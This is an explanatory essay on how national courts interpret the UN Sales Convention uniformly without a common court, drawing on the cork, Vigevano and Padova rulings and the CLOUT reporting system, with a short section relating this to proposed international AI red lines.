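# Uniform interpretation of treaties by national courts with no supreme tribunal, and what it implies for AI red lines

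## Treaties that only national courts apply

The aim of uniform interpretation is for judges in different countries to give the same treaty text the same meaning. Some treaties have an international court that can settle what the words mean, as the Court of Justice in Luxembourg does for the European Union's treaties, but many do not. In those cases, governments negotiate the text, each state brings it into force at home, and national judges then apply it, with no international tribunal to correct a reading that differs from those in other countries. The best-documented case is the 1980 United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (the Sales Convention, or CISG), a common contract law for cross-border trade in goods.

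### One cork dispute, two courts

In 2000 Chateau des Charmes, a winery in Ontario, ordered corks by telephone from Sabaté, a French manufacturer with a subsidiary in California. They agreed on quantity, price and delivery, but didn't discuss where disputes would be heard. Later that year the winery telephoned a second order on the same terms. Sabaté shipped 1.2 million corks from France in eleven batches and sent an invoice for each, with a clause in French giving the commercial court of Perpignan sole jurisdiction over any dispute. The winery then found a foul taste in its wine, blamed the corks, apparently withdrew about a million bottles, and sued in California. Canada, the United States and France had all joined the Sales Convention, so the same articles governed whether the Perpignan clause was part of the contract. An American court answered that question in *Chateau des Charmes Wines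 Ltd. v. Sabate USA Inc., Sabate S.A* (2003), and a Canadian court in *Chateau Des Charmes Wines Ltd. v. Sabate, USA, Inc* (2005). Both judgments are in the case-law database UNILEX.

The Ninth Circuit, the American federal appeals court for the western states, held that the telephone calls had made complete contracts without the clause. Under the Convention, a new term about settling disputes is a material change, and a buyer does not agree to it just by taking delivery and paying without objecting. A lower court then dismissed the case because the dispute had so little to do with California, and the winery sued again in Ontario.

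The Ontario judge called the American reading of the Convention persuasive and agreed with it about the first order. The judge was inclined to disagree about the later orders, because by then the winery knew of the clause from the paperwork and had ordered again without protest. The case still stayed in Ontario, largely because nobody could separate the damage done by each order, and the judge saw no sense in two trials. Had the winery sued over the second order alone, the difference could have decided where the case was heard. The judge was inclined to send such a claim to France, whereas under the American ruling there was no Perpignan clause to enforce.

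It is unclear what the two courts disagreed about. The Ontario judge attributed the difference to the evidence, and the sellers complained that the American court had missed that there was more than one order. Yet the American court mentioned both telephone calls and rejected the argument that a series of invoices adds up to an agreement. The courts therefore seem to have disagreed, at least partly, about what counts as consent under the Convention. No court could resolve that disagreement. The US Supreme Court had already declined to review the American ruling, and the Supreme Court of Canada could have corrected the Ontario ruling only for Canada.

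When national courts read a treaty differently and nobody can reconcile their readings, the law that applies to a contract depends on where someone files suit. Neumann (2015), in *Is the Albert H. Kritzer Database Telling Us More Than We Know?*, says traders then face either costly forum shopping, in which they look for the most favorable court, or consequences they cannot know in advance.

### What the Sales Convention covers

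The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafted the Sales Convention, and a UN conference in Vienna adopted it on 11 April 1980. It took effect on 1 January 1988. In August 2026 the United Nations Treaty Collection listed 97 parties, a number that has not changed since Rwanda joined in September 2023. The United Kingdom and India are the most notable countries that have not joined.

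The Convention governs how a contract of sale is formed and what buyer and seller owe each other. Under its first article, which CISG-online's *Contracting States* reproduces, it applies when the two businesses are in different states that have both joined, or when a court's ordinary rules for choosing between legal systems lead to the law of a state that has joined. It applies by default, so traders who want some other law have to opt out, and many small firms presumably don't know that it governs their sales until a dispute arises.

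An earlier attempt at a common sales law, in 1964, attracted fewer than ten states. According to Neumann, the drafters of the 1980 text deliberately chose open and broad wording so that more governments could accept it, which left more to judges. In a typical example, a buyer who receives faulty goods must notify the seller within a "reasonable time" after the buyer discovered the fault or ought to have discovered it, or lose the right to complain. The text sets an outer limit of two years but does not specify a number of days within it, so judges in 97 states have to decide how long is reasonable.

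### How a treaty becomes law that a judge applies

A treaty binds states, but the constitution of a judge's own country determines whether the judge may use it to decide a dispute between a winery and a cork maker. The two courts in the cork case applied the same articles on different legal grounds. In the United States, the President had submitted the Convention to the Senate, which approved it. The Ninth Circuit therefore treated it as "valid and binding federal law" and applied its articles directly. Lawyers call such a treaty self-executing. Ontario's legislature had enacted the Convention through a provincial law, the International Sale of Goods Act (Pribetic, 2009). A domestic law that gives a treaty effect inside a country is called an implementing statute.

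Dewanto's *Implementing Treaties in Municipal Courts* describes the general pattern. In "dualist" countries, every treaty needs an implementing statute before judges can use it. In "monist" countries, treaties can enter domestic law directly, but judges still decide whether a given provision can operate without further legislation. For *International Law in National Legal Systems*, Verdier and Versteeg compiled data on 101 countries from 1815 to 2013 and found that national systems have become more likely to give treaties direct effect and to rank them above domestic law. Over the same period, those systems also came to require advance approval from the legislature for more kinds of treaty.

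The way a treaty enters national law affects uniformity because, where a statute gives effect to the treaty, judges work from the statute's text. *The Interpretation of UNCITRAL Law in Australian Courts* (Hayward 2025) lists ten Australian statutes or parts of statutes that give effect to the Sales Convention, and reports that scholars count their wording among the possible reasons why Australian judges have been slow to read the convention internationally. Norway went further and enacted its own translation, a method that one Norwegian commentator, quoted by Neumann, called a "major mistake". The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the general rules for all treaties, and its Article 27 bars a state from using its own law as an excuse for not performing a treaty. But that is a complaint for one government to make against another, and it does not free a Norwegian judge to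 ignore the Norwegian statute.

### Binding and persuasive rulings

Inside one country, disagreement between courts is usually temporary. Lower-court judges follow the supreme court because national law obliges them to, or because, as Neumann observes, they know that their decisions may otherwise be overturned on appeal. Neither reason applies between countries. A litigant who loses in Toronto cannot appeal to a court in Washington or Paris, and a supreme court has authority only over the courts that its own constitution places beneath it.

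A foreign ruling is therefore persuasive authority, which a judge may follow for its reasoning but does not have to. Several courts have said so expressly about the Sales Convention, according to UNCITRAL's digest of case law. In a 2004 ruling summarized in CISG-online's *Cross-citations in CISG case law*, the Tribunale di Padova in Italy held that foreign decisions did not bind it but that courts must consider them very carefully.

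The winery wanted its American victory to bind the sellers, not just persuade the Ontario judge. Its lawyers argued that the sellers had contested the Perpignan clause in California and lost, so they could not reopen the point in Ontario. The House of Lords once accepted such an argument, holding cargo buyers in England to a Dutch court's decision that they had to sue in Sudan. The Ontario judge accepted the principle but thought it unfair to apply it here, since the winery had sued the sellers in a court that they had successfully resisted. In any case, such a rule binds only the parties to the earlier lawsuit, so another winery and cork maker could argue the same point again.

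Even within one country, the supreme court does not always settle how a treaty should be interpreted. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) told US judges in a guide from about 2013 that a little over a hundred lower-court decisions had referred to the Sales Convention, but no Supreme Court decision had analyzed it.

### The general rules for reading treaties

If all judges read treaties by the same rules, they might reach the same answers without a common court. Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provide such rules, which judges can use when a treaty has no instructions of its own on interpretation. Hayward gives the example of the 1958 New York Convention on arbitral awards, into which courts read these principles. The Sales Convention has its own instruction in Article 7, which requires courts to consider the convention's international character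 and the need for uniform application.

Under Article 31, judges start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, any annexes, and agreements that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Judges must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, any later practice in applying it that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law that bind the parties. Under Article 32, they may also use the preparatory work, meaning the drafts and the records of the negotiations, to confirm a meaning already reached, or to find one where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

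These rules give little help in deciding whether a buyer of machine parts who reports a fault after five weeks has done so within a "reasonable time". The ordinary meaning of the phrase doesn't specify a number. The context includes the two-year limit, but that doesn't show whether five weeks is too long. The Convention's purpose is to promote trade, which could support either a short period to protect sellers or a longer one to protect buyers. Later practice counts under these rules only if it shows that the parties agree, and rulings from a dozen countries hardly show agreement among 97 states. The preparatory work is unlikely to contain a precise answer, because the drafters chose broad words to win acceptance. Two careful judges could apply all of these rules and still arrive at time limits that differ by weeks.

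Article 31 also does not fix how much weight each element carries, so judges trained to follow the wording closely and those trained to look to its purpose can both claim to be applying it. Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, begin their commentary on the article by conceding that no legal text can be perfect enough to avoid all doubt about its scope or meaning.

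The Sales Convention is also harder to apply uniformly because it has six equally authoritative versions, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, judges presume that the terms mean the same in each. If a comparison reveals a difference that the other rules of interpretation do not resolve, judges adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose. This works only if someone compares the versions, and a judge who reads only one has no reason to suspect a difference. Some differences were errors. The United Nations Treaty Collection records corrections to the Arabic text in 1999 and 2000 and to the Russian text in 2000, more than a decade after the Convention took effect.

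### Same text, same method, same outcome

"Uniform" can mean that all judges work from the same words, that they read those words the same way, or that they would decide the same facts alike. A treaty can be uniform in one of these senses without being uniform in the others.

The words of the Sales Convention differ slightly between countries, partly because of statutes and translations and partly because states can join with reservations. UNCITRAL lists nine states, including Argentina, Chile, Russia and Vietnam, that have excluded the rule allowing unwritten contracts. The exclusion applies whenever one of the parties has its place of business in such a state. If the winery had been in Chile, neither court could have relied on that rule to find a contract in a telephone call. Saudi Arabia, which joined in 2023, excluded all of Part III, which covers the rights and duties of buyer and seller.

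Judges using a shared method set aside what a term means in their own national law, which lawyers call autonomous interpretation, and look at how courts in other countries have interpreted the same article. A federal judge in Illinois did this in 2004, using cases from Germany, Italy and the Netherlands to decide how long a buyer has to examine goods and report a fault (Vestal 2005). Bisazza (2004) thought the ruling was more important for the judge's method than for its answer.

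Traders care about the result courts reach. Neumann takes the viewpoint of a small firm with no legal expertise and asks whether the courts of all the member states would apply the rules in the same way to the same facts. The Padova judges held that autonomous interpretation, though a shared method, is inadequate by itself to secure uniformity, and the cork case supports this. Both courts worked from the same English words, and the Ontario judge considered the American ruling and accepted most of its reasoning, but the two courts still disagreed about the second order.

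Some of these three kinds of uniformity are easier to measure than others. Anyone can compare the statutes, translations and reservations. Method can be partly measured, because judges often name the foreign rulings they have used and researchers can count them. CISG-online publishes such counts but warns that they are only a rough indicator. A judge may cite a foreign ruling but ignore it, or follow one without mentioning it.

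Outcomes are the hardest to measure. Different courts almost never receive the same facts. The cork case, in which the same parties litigated the same clause in two countries, is a rare exception. The next best method is to compare how judges in different countries applied a rule that comes up often, such as the time for giving notice, to roughly similar facts. This covers only disputes that end in an available ruling. Neumann tested a large case database on decisions from Germany and China and concluded that it could help researchers study matters such as how openly courts explain their decisions, but that it had limits as a basis for generalizing about the whole trading community.

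### AI red lines

An AI red line is an agreed prohibition on a specified AI behavior or use that states consider unacceptable in all circumstances. A red line on use limits what people may do with a system, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. A red line on behavior prohibits the system itself from doing certain things, such as copying itself without human approval, even if a user asks it to.

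The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international bans on certain AI behaviors or uses. Its supporters want precise wording, but some of them expect doubtful cases. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes one boundary for what is clearly acceptable, another for what is clearly not, and a grey area between them that case studies would gradually narrow. Under a treaty with no international court, national judges would do much of that narrowing, each using one country's legal terms. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) points out that some proposed lines rest on terms, such as defamation and discrimination, whose meanings already differ between jurisdictions. It is unclear whether an international ban applied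 only by national courts would come to mean the same thing everywhere.

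## The duty to interpret the Sales Convention uniformly

Article 7 of the Sales Convention governs how courts interpret the treaty. Its first paragraph, which lawyers call a uniform interpretation clause, requires courts to consider the Convention's international character, the need for uniform application, and good faith in international trade. The second paragraph sets out what to do when the Convention covers a subject but gives no answer. Neither paragraph mentions foreign rulings or provides a penalty for a court that ignores it.

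### What judges must have regard to

Courts cited in UNCITRAL's digest take the reference to international character to forbid reading the Convention through national law, and one of them warned against "any ethnocentric approaches". The Tribunale di Padova followed this approach in *SO.M.AGRI s.a.s. v. Erzeugerorganisation Marchfeldgemüse GmbH & Co. KG* (2004), where an Austrian company had sold potatoes and other produce to an Italian firm that had not paid. The Convention applies only to sales but does not define a sale. The judge set aside the Italian civil code's definition and derived one from the Convention's articles on each side's duties. The seller must deliver the goods, transfer ownership and hand over any documents, and the buyer must pay and take delivery. A contract on those terms is a sale under the Convention, even if Italian law would classify it differently.

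Judges cannot read every term this way. The Convention sometimes refers to "private international law", the rules by which a court chooses between legal systems, and the Padova judge gave that phrase the meaning it has in the court's own country. Some courts go further and consult rulings on their domestic sales law where its wording resembles the Convention's. UNCITRAL reports this practice, but also reports that another court said to avoid domestic case law. One court also said that, where the wording is ambiguous, the English version carries the most weight, followed by the French, because delegates negotiated mainly in English. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the equal authority of the Convention's six language versions.

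Courts have inferred from the need for uniformity that they should take account of foreign decisions on the Convention, and Hayward adds the drafting history and international scholarship to the material they must consider. The phrase "regard is to be had" requires judges to consider this material but not to follow it. A judge who studies the foreign rulings and gives reasons for departing from them has presumably complied, while one who never looked at them has not, even if the answer is the same.

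Courts have stretched good faith, the third consideration, furthest. Under the first paragraph's wording, good faith concerns how judges interpret the Convention, not how traders behave. One decision applied it this way, holding that a buyer need not give notice before ending the contract if the seller has already declared "unambiguously and definitely" that it will not perform. Other courts treat good faith as a general principle that binds the parties themselves. UNCITRAL lists rulings that required parties to cooperate and exchange information, awarded damages for conduct contrary to good faith, and refused to enforce a jurisdiction clause that appeared on the back of a contract. One court excused a buyer from declaring the contract at an end, although the Convention expressly requires it. The Padova judge thought it would be contrary to good faith for a seller to sue a few days after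 payment fell due without asking for an explanation, but found nothing wrong with suing after six months. The Convention does not specify a waiting period, so another judge could set a different limit.

### The order of steps for filling a gap

The second paragraph of Article 7 deals with questions that the drafters left open. A judge first asks whether the Convention governs the matter. If it does not, the answer comes from national law or from another uniform convention. If it does, but no article expressly settles the question, the judge looks for a general principle on which the Convention rests, such as the parties' freedom to agree on their own terms. If there is no such principle, the judge may turn to national law, which one court described as a "last resort". That law may be another country's, depending on the court's rules for choosing between legal systems.

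In *Rheinland Versicherungen v. Atlarex s.r.l* (2000), the Tribunale di Vigevano took these steps to decide who bore the burden of proof. Atlarex, an Italian firm, had sold rubber sheets to a German company, which made them into soles for an Austrian shoemaker. A Russian customer returned the shoes because the soles wore out quickly. The German company's insurer paid for the loss and sued Atlarex, but had sold all the shoes without keeping a sample. No expert could examine the soles, so it mattered a great deal who had to prove the defect.

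No article of the Convention expressly settles who must prove that goods are defective. A Swiss appeal court in Ticino had concluded that national law should therefore decide. The Vigevano judge disagreed, finding that the Convention does govern proof, since Article 79 excuses a party prevented from performing by an obstacle beyond its control only if that party proves the obstacle. To fill the gap, the judge inferred from Article 79 the principle that whoever asserts a right must prove the facts behind it. The insurer could not prove those facts, which was one of the reasons it lost. The judge did not need national law, but noted that Italian and German law would also have put the burden on the buyer.

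The order of the steps is strict, but judges have considerable freedom in the first. A court that places a matter outside the Convention applies national law without looking for a general principle. UNCITRAL records disagreements of this kind about the burden of proof, set-off (cancelling one debt against another) and the interest rate on late payments. The Convention entitles a creditor to interest but gives no rate. According to Graffi (2001), in *Overview of Recent Italian Court Decisions on the CISG*, the 1964 sales law set the rate at one percent above the official discount rate in the seller's country, but every attempt to fix a rate at the 1980 conference failed. Most courts now apply a national rate, while some derive one from the Convention's general principles.

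### Why autonomous interpretation is not enough

Two judges can put their national laws aside and still disagree. The Convention does not specify, for example, whether a buyer's notice of a defect has to be in writing. Under Article 11, a contract of sale needs no particular form. Various courts have reasoned from this that informality is a general principle of the Convention, so a telephone call is enough. Another court, which UNCITRAL also cites, pointed out that the buyer has to send the notice and that the Convention has rules about its content. It thought both points suggested a written document, and told buyers to use registered mail, a telegram or some other reliable means. Both arguments rely on the Convention's text and structure, and Article 7 contains no rule for choosing between a broad principle and a close reading of the relevant article.

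This is why the Tribunale di Padova called autonomous interpretation insufficient by itself. The method keeps out national meanings, but it can still leave several answers that the text allows. Traders could often accept any of these answers, as long as every court gave the same one. A judge cannot learn from the text which answer other courts have chosen, and so has to read their rulings.

The same case shows that foreign rulings do not always resolve the difficulty either. The Italian buyer owed about 41 million lire but argued that the Austrian seller owed it 245 million for summer potatoes, and that the debts should cancel out. The judge acknowledged that courts and scholars disagreed about whether the Convention governs set-off, and held that it does not. This was the majority view, and the judge cited two German appeal courts in support. Germany's supreme court later held that the Convention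 does govern set-off if both debts arise from one contract and the Convention applies to that contract. The potato debts apparently arose from separate sales, so the German rule would probably not have changed the outcome in Padova. Still, the judge had conscientiously adopted the prevailing foreign view and was later at odds with Germany's highest court.

### How much weight a foreign ruling carries

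Courts agree more readily that they should consult foreign rulings than on what to do with them. A minority of scholars hold that foreign rulings are binding. Graffi mentions one who advocated a "supranational stare decisis", named after the common-law rule that courts must follow precedent. This would produce uniformity if courts could apply it, but they would need a way to rank courts that have no authority over each other. If the earliest ruling always prevailed, one trial judge's hasty decision could settle the law for 97 countries. The Vigevano and Padova judges both rejected the idea that foreign rulings are binding.

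Under a weaker version, judges would follow a settled foreign reading unless they had good reason not to. Perhaps the closest judicial statement of this comes from an arbitration case, *TCL Air Conditioner v Castel Electronics* (2014), which Hayward quotes. Australia's Full Federal Court called it "essential" to pay due regard to the reasoned decisions of other countries, and spoke of "sensitivity or deference" to them where necessary. Deference goes beyond persuasion, since a judge who defers may adopt a reading he or she would not have reached alone. But this approach works only where foreign courts agree, and they disagree on questions such as set-off.

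Most courts have used milder language. In *Usinor Industeel v. Leeco Steel Products* (2002), a federal court in Illinois referred to an Australian ruling and noted that, according to commentators, courts "should consider" foreign decisions. A Serbian arbitration tribunal used similar wording in 2009. Under such wording, a judge who reads a foreign ruling and finds it unconvincing can decide otherwise and still fulfill the duty.

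Three European supreme courts have since endorsed the duty, in statements collected by CISG-online. In a 2017 case about Italian knitwear, Austria's Supreme Court (OGH) said that Article 7 requires judges to take account of case law from other states. The court held that one side's standard terms become part of a contract only if that side sends them to the other or makes them accessible. The OGH (2018) repeated the rule.

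In 2019, the Supreme Court of Norway called international case law "particularly relevant" to interpreting the Convention because of Article 7. According to the court's summary, *Carrier delivered goods despite a stoppage order from the seller* (2019), a Canadian seller had told a carrier to stop a delivery, but the carrier delivered the goods anyway, and the Norwegian buyer went bankrupt. Four of the five justices held the carrier liable for the seller's loss. It was the court's first published decision interpreting the Convention, according to CISG-online's *Norwegian Supreme Court interprets seller's right of stoppage*, and few other Norwegian courts had interpreted it. A judge in such a country has hardly any local case law to rely on, and so has a practical as well as a legal reason to look abroad.

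Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, also in 2019, extended the duty to foreign scholarly writing. Schroeter recounts in *Case 1980* that a Swiss state-owned body had bought electricity meters from a Slovenian bidder on terms that provided for Swiss law. The Convention is part of Swiss law, so the court had to decide whether the parties had chosen it or only the domestic rules. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the court confirmed the prevailing opinion among scholars and in foreign case law that a choice of a member state's law includes the Convention. Following foreign courts is easy when they mostly agree, but none of the three supreme courts' statements explains what a judge should do with an established foreign reading that seems wrong.

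### The forty foreign rulings in Vigevano

Judges can cite foreign rulings without using them. The Vigevano judgment is the best-known case for examining whether a court used the rulings it cited. Graffi counted 40 foreign rulings and arbitral awards in it, written in many languages. Italian judges had rarely cited foreign rulings before then. A court in Cuneo had cited two foreign cases in 1996, and one in Pavia had cited a single Swiss ruling, written in Italian, in 1999.

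Franco Ferrari thought the importance of the Vigevano ruling "self-evident". Schwenzer (2014), in *Divergent Interpretations*, dismissed most of the Italian courts' citations of foreign decisions as "just a formalistic exercise". She gave the example of courts citing numerous decisions to show that the Convention applies when both firms are in member states, which is already explicit in Article 1. Ferrante, by contrast, praises the Italian rulings as few but good, and attentive to foreign precedents.

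Schwenzer's example does not fit Vigevano. The judge found that the Convention applied because Italy and Germany had both joined, and cited no foreign case for it. Foreign rulings did contribute to the judge's reasoning on the time for reporting defects. The judge cited courts that had rejected notice after four months, three months, two months and even 25 days, and two that had accepted it after one month. The German company had complained more than four months after delivery, later than any of the cited courts had allowed. The judge did not apply these periods mechanically, and accepted that four months might have been soon enough if the insurer had proved that the defect was undetectable.

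The Tribunale di Vigevano reported the Ticino ruling and an arbitral award that supported the opposite view on the burden of proof, and explained why it disagreed. About eight of the forty decisions went against the positions the judge adopted. A judge who cited foreign cases only for show would have had little reason to include those eight or so.

Other parts of the judgment support Schwenzer's view. Ten of the citations support a list of matters outside the Convention, such as the assignment of debts and the authority of agents, none of which the judge had to decide. The Padova judgment, four years later, cites nine of the ten in the same order. Two of the nine concerned set-off, which mattered in Padova, but the other seven were as unnecessary there as in Vigevano.

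The Padova court also cited a French supreme court ruling of 26 June 2001 to support the view that the Convention applies automatically, even when neither side's lawyers mention it. But Schwenzer cites what appears to be the same ruling as authority that lawyers who argue a case under French law thereby exclude the Convention, whether or not they knew it applied. The Padova court rejected that position for Italian law without noting that the French court held it, so a reader who relied on its citation would think the two courts agreed.

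Part of the Vigevano judgment can therefore fairly be called a formality, but not the passages on notice and proof. Even in those passages, foreign case law probably did not change who won, because the insurer had no evidence and the buyer would have had to prove the defect under Italian law too. The forty decisions also came from fewer countries than one might expect, since more than half were German.

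### When a court ignores the duty

In December 1999, a few months before the Vigevano judgment, Italy's Supreme Court applied the Convention to a distribution agreement without citing any foreign case. According to Graffi, its conclusion contradicted those of courts in all other countries. No further appeal was possible, and Italian trial judges look to that court for guidance.

The usual remedy elsewhere is an appeal, but appeal courts mainly correct results. A higher court that agrees with a decision has little reason to overturn it just because the judge cited only local cases, and it may have the same habit itself. Persuasion has sometimes done more than compulsion to change courts' approach. German courts at first gave buyers only a few days to examine goods and report a fault, in line with German domestic law. Schwenzer credits comparative scholarship with convincing them to allow about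 a month. Austria's Supreme Court kept to a fortnight, following Austrian scholars who disliked the change, and no one could compel it to allow longer.

Sometimes an observer cannot tell whether a court has complied. Lookofsky (2011) sees a conflict between Denmark's duty under Article 7 and Danish judges' tradition of giving reasons so brief that readers learn little about the basis of a decision. A Danish judgment would look the same whether or not the judge had studied foreign rulings.

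The duty is nonetheless a legal one. Hayward describes it as binding under public international law, under which a state is responsible for the conduct of its courts. One government could therefore complain, in principle, that another's judges were disregarding Article 7. But the Sales Convention provides no procedure for such complaints and names no court to hear them, and no government seems ever to have made one. The loss usually falls on a single trader, and the complaining government would have to prove that a judge had failed to consider something, which is much harder than proving that a state has broken a definite rule.

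The Convention has been law in Australia for more than 30 years, but courts there have not given it the international reading that Article 7 requires. They face no sanction for this, so Hayward's proposals depend on judges who already want to comply. He recommends that courts remind lawyers to check whether the Convention applies and how they must interpret it, and that judges invite outside experts to make submissions as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court.

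### Uniform interpretation clauses elsewhere

Drafters have kept using the clause despite weak enforcement. Ribeiro-Bidaoui (2020), in *The International Obligation of the Uniform and Autonomous Interpretation*, calls it a "standard" clause. The 1974 UN convention on time limits for sales claims already had a version that mentioned international character and uniformity but not good faith. The Hague Conference on Private International Law, an intergovernmental body that prepares treaties on cross-border private disputes, later used similar wording, including in its 2005 convention on agreements about which court will hear a dispute.

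UNCITRAL's Model Law on arbitration had no instructions on interpretation in its original 1985 version. Legislatures can enact a model law with or without changes, and it then becomes ordinary domestic legislation, which judges would normally be free to read like any other statute. In 2006 UNCITRAL added Article 2A, modelled on Article 7 of the Sales Convention. The new article refers to the law's international "origin" instead of its "character", because the law is not a treaty. Australian legislatures have since put the same instruction into eight state and territory acts on domestic arbitration, so a judge there has to consider international uniformity even in a dispute between two local firms.

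Where a treaty has no clause on uniform interpretation, as with the New York Convention, courts fall back on the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The theory is less settled than the practice, and Mola and Poncibo (2018) examine whether those rules should govern uniform private law conventions.

Australia offers a rough test of how much the clause matters. Its courts apply the Sales Convention, which has the clause, the Model Law, which copied it, and the New York Convention, which has none. Hayward finds that Australian judges now routinely read both arbitration texts in an international spirit but still do not read the Sales Convention that way. The presence of a clause cannot explain this pattern. Scholars have suggested the wording of the Australian statutes and the procedural nature of arbitration law as causes. Hayward adds a practical difference, which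 is that Australian judges in arbitration cases often rely on rulings from Singapore, Hong Kong and New Zealand, whose common-law systems resemble their own. Those places have had far less influence on how Australian courts read the Sales Convention.

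## How a foreign ruling reaches a judge

A judge can consider a foreign ruling only if a court has published it, somebody has found it, and the judge can read it. Rulings on the Sales Convention come from many countries and are written in many languages, so they often reach a foreign court only through a chain of volunteers, officials and translators.

### A contract made on WhatsApp

In September 2020 Fertilizantes Tocantins, a Brazilian company, agreed over WhatsApp to buy 45,000 metric tons of fertilizer from an American seller at $145 a ton. The seller never delivered, and argued that there was no contract because it had not sent an email accepting the offer. On 4 March 2024 a federal court in Florida held that the messages formed a contract, since the Convention does not require a contract to take any particular form. It awarded the buyer about $6.8 million in damages.

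Suppose a judge in São Paulo now has to decide whether a chat exchange made a contract of sale. The official way for a ruling from Florida to reach that judge is through Case Law on UNCITRAL Texts (CLOUT), which UNCITRAL founded in 1988 to collect court rulings and arbitral awards on its treaties and model laws. CLOUT depends on people in each country to notice a ruling and send in a summary. Some are national correspondents, experts whom governments appoint to monitor their own courts. Others are volunteers or work for partner institutions such as the German Arbitration Institute.

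In its user guide, UNCITRAL (2018) asks correspondents for rulings that interpret or apply one of its texts, including rulings that a text does not apply. It prefers final decisions, and gives a lower court's ruling less priority once an appeal court has decided the case. Even a ruling that meets these criteria may never enter CLOUT if no one in the country sends it in. In a questionnaire from about 2020, which appears in the OECD's *Case Law on UNCITRAL Texts (CLOUT) Database*, an UNCITRAL official listed among the system's main problems that correspondents were unpaid and "largely unrecognised". Forty-three states had appointed correspondents by then, fewer than half as many as had joined the Sales Convention.

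### What a one-page summary leaves out

Someone sent in the Florida ruling, and UNCITRAL featured it as case 2283 in its December 2025 newsletter. The summary follows the order that UNCITRAL's *Introduction to the CLOUT system* (2022) prescribes for contributors: the facts, each side's arguments, any earlier proceedings and then the decision. UNCITRAL's staff review and edit each draft. The finished summary is usually no longer than a page, and the user guide calls it a "pointer", meant to help readers decide whether to look up the full judgment.

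A judge who relied on the summary alone would miss some of the court's reasoning. The summary gives the interest the buyer received up to the judgment ($959,155.27) and states that the rate came from Florida law, but it does not explain why the court chose that rate. Courts disagree about where to find a rate, so a foreign judge would learn which side the Florida court took but not whether it had considered the alternative. The summary also mentions no foreign rulings, so a reader cannot tell whether the Florida judge consulted any.

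A reader could answer both questions from the full judgment. UNCITRAL adds a link to the original text where one is available, but guarantees only that the link worked on the day the contributor submitted the summary. The user guide also disclaims responsibility for errors and omissions on behalf of everyone involved in the system. A careful lawyer would therefore not cite a ruling from its CLOUT summary alone.

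The Florida summary appeared more than 21 months after the judgment. The same newsletter included a Moroccan insolvency ruling from April 2025, less than eight months old, and a Russian ruling on the Sales Convention from November 2014. In its first newsletter of the following year, UNCITRAL (2026) presented a Tokyo insolvency ruling from November 2003. UNCITRAL chose these cases to feature, so the typical delay can't be inferred from them, but a CLOUT summary can evidently appear more than twenty years after the ruling.

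### Translation and indexing

UNCITRAL's staff have each summary translated into the other official UN languages. In December 2025 the Florida summary existed only in English, and the other five versions were pending. The wait may be getting longer because the UN is short of cash. According to UNCITRAL's *Possible cost-saving and efficiency enhancing measures* (2026), the UN office in Vienna that handles its documents warned of "significant delays" to papers that governments do not need for their meetings. CLOUT summaries are probably among those papers.

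Even a complete set of translations would not include Portuguese, the language of the buyer's country. The judge in São Paulo would have to read the summary in English or Spanish. Italian, German, Dutch and Japanese judges are in the same position. The full judgment stays in the language in which the court wrote it, since only the summary is translated.

Readers then find the case through the articles it concerns. The heading of case 2283 lists fourteen articles of the Sales Convention, including Article 11 on form, and one article of a UN treaty on electronic communications. Contributors can also list, in square brackets, an article the court did not cite if they think the decision clearly interprets it. Summaries of cases on UNCITRAL's arbitration and insolvency model laws also carry subject keywords, but the contributors' guide does not allow them for other texts. A lawyer with a question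 about WhatsApp messages therefore has to look under Article 11 and read through the cases there, including disputes about telephone calls and unsigned paper.

### From a printed collection to a web page

UNCITRAL issued the first CLOUT summaries on paper on 17 May 1993, five years after it founded the system, and mailed copies of the full rulings to anyone who paid for photocopying and postage. It later built an online database, which held 1,857 cases from 71 jurisdictions by June 2020. UNCITRAL's *Search CLOUT cases* now lists more than 2,300 cases from more than 90 jurisdictions, on fourteen texts. Judging by the case numbers, the collection has grown by about 80 cases a year since 2020.

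UNCITRAL announced in December 2025 that it would close the database for budgetary reasons, and by the end of April 2026 it had moved the summaries to its main website and shut the database down. It had already acknowledged, in the agenda of its *CLOUT Network Meeting* (2025), that the database was hard to use and that there was no money for further improvements. The pages on the main website are fairly basic. UNCITRAL's *CLOUT abstracts on the Convention on the Limitation Period*, for example, lists a link, the article numbers and the country for each case. In April UNCITRAL was still arranging a search engine, and the search options it listed were country, text, article, case title and case number, but not subject. Its law library also lost both of its dedicated posts in 2026.

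On 9 July 2026, UNCITRAL announced an agreement with Jus Mundi, a legal research firm in Paris, to put all the CLOUT summaries on the firm's open-access platform, where users can search them with its multilingual tools. The press release, Daily Jus' *The UNCITRAL Secretariat and Jus Mundi Announce Collaboration to Expand Global Access* (2026), appeared on the company's own news site. In 2024, governments had required that any outsourcing keep access free, leave the intellectual property rights with UNCITRAL, and keep the summaries available in all six languages. If the arrangement works, the judge in São Paulo will find the Florida case more easily than in the old database. But the agreement covers only the summaries, so it will not supply the reasoning they leave out.

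### How many rulings get through

In 2025 CLOUT added 82 cases from 36 jurisdictions. UNCITRAL reports that 22.4 percent of them (18 or 19 cases) concerned the Sales Convention. For the same year, Alper (2025), in *Empirical Findings CISG 2025*, counted 231 reported Convention cases for Pace University in New York, which runs one of the main databases on the Convention. The Netherlands again had the most, followed by the United States.

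CLOUT's additions for 2025 include older cases, such as the Florida ruling of 2024 and the Russian one of 2014, so comparing them with Alper's total doesn't show that CLOUT recorded one in twelve of the year's rulings. Alper's total covers cases reported by 24 December 2025, and she warns that courts and contributors report some rulings late. Her total also includes rulings that found the Convention did not apply, and some that used it only to help interpret domestic law. Neither figure measures how many times courts applied the Convention in 2025, and nobody has that number. Still, the gap suggests that a lawyer who searched only CLOUT would miss most of the recent rulings.

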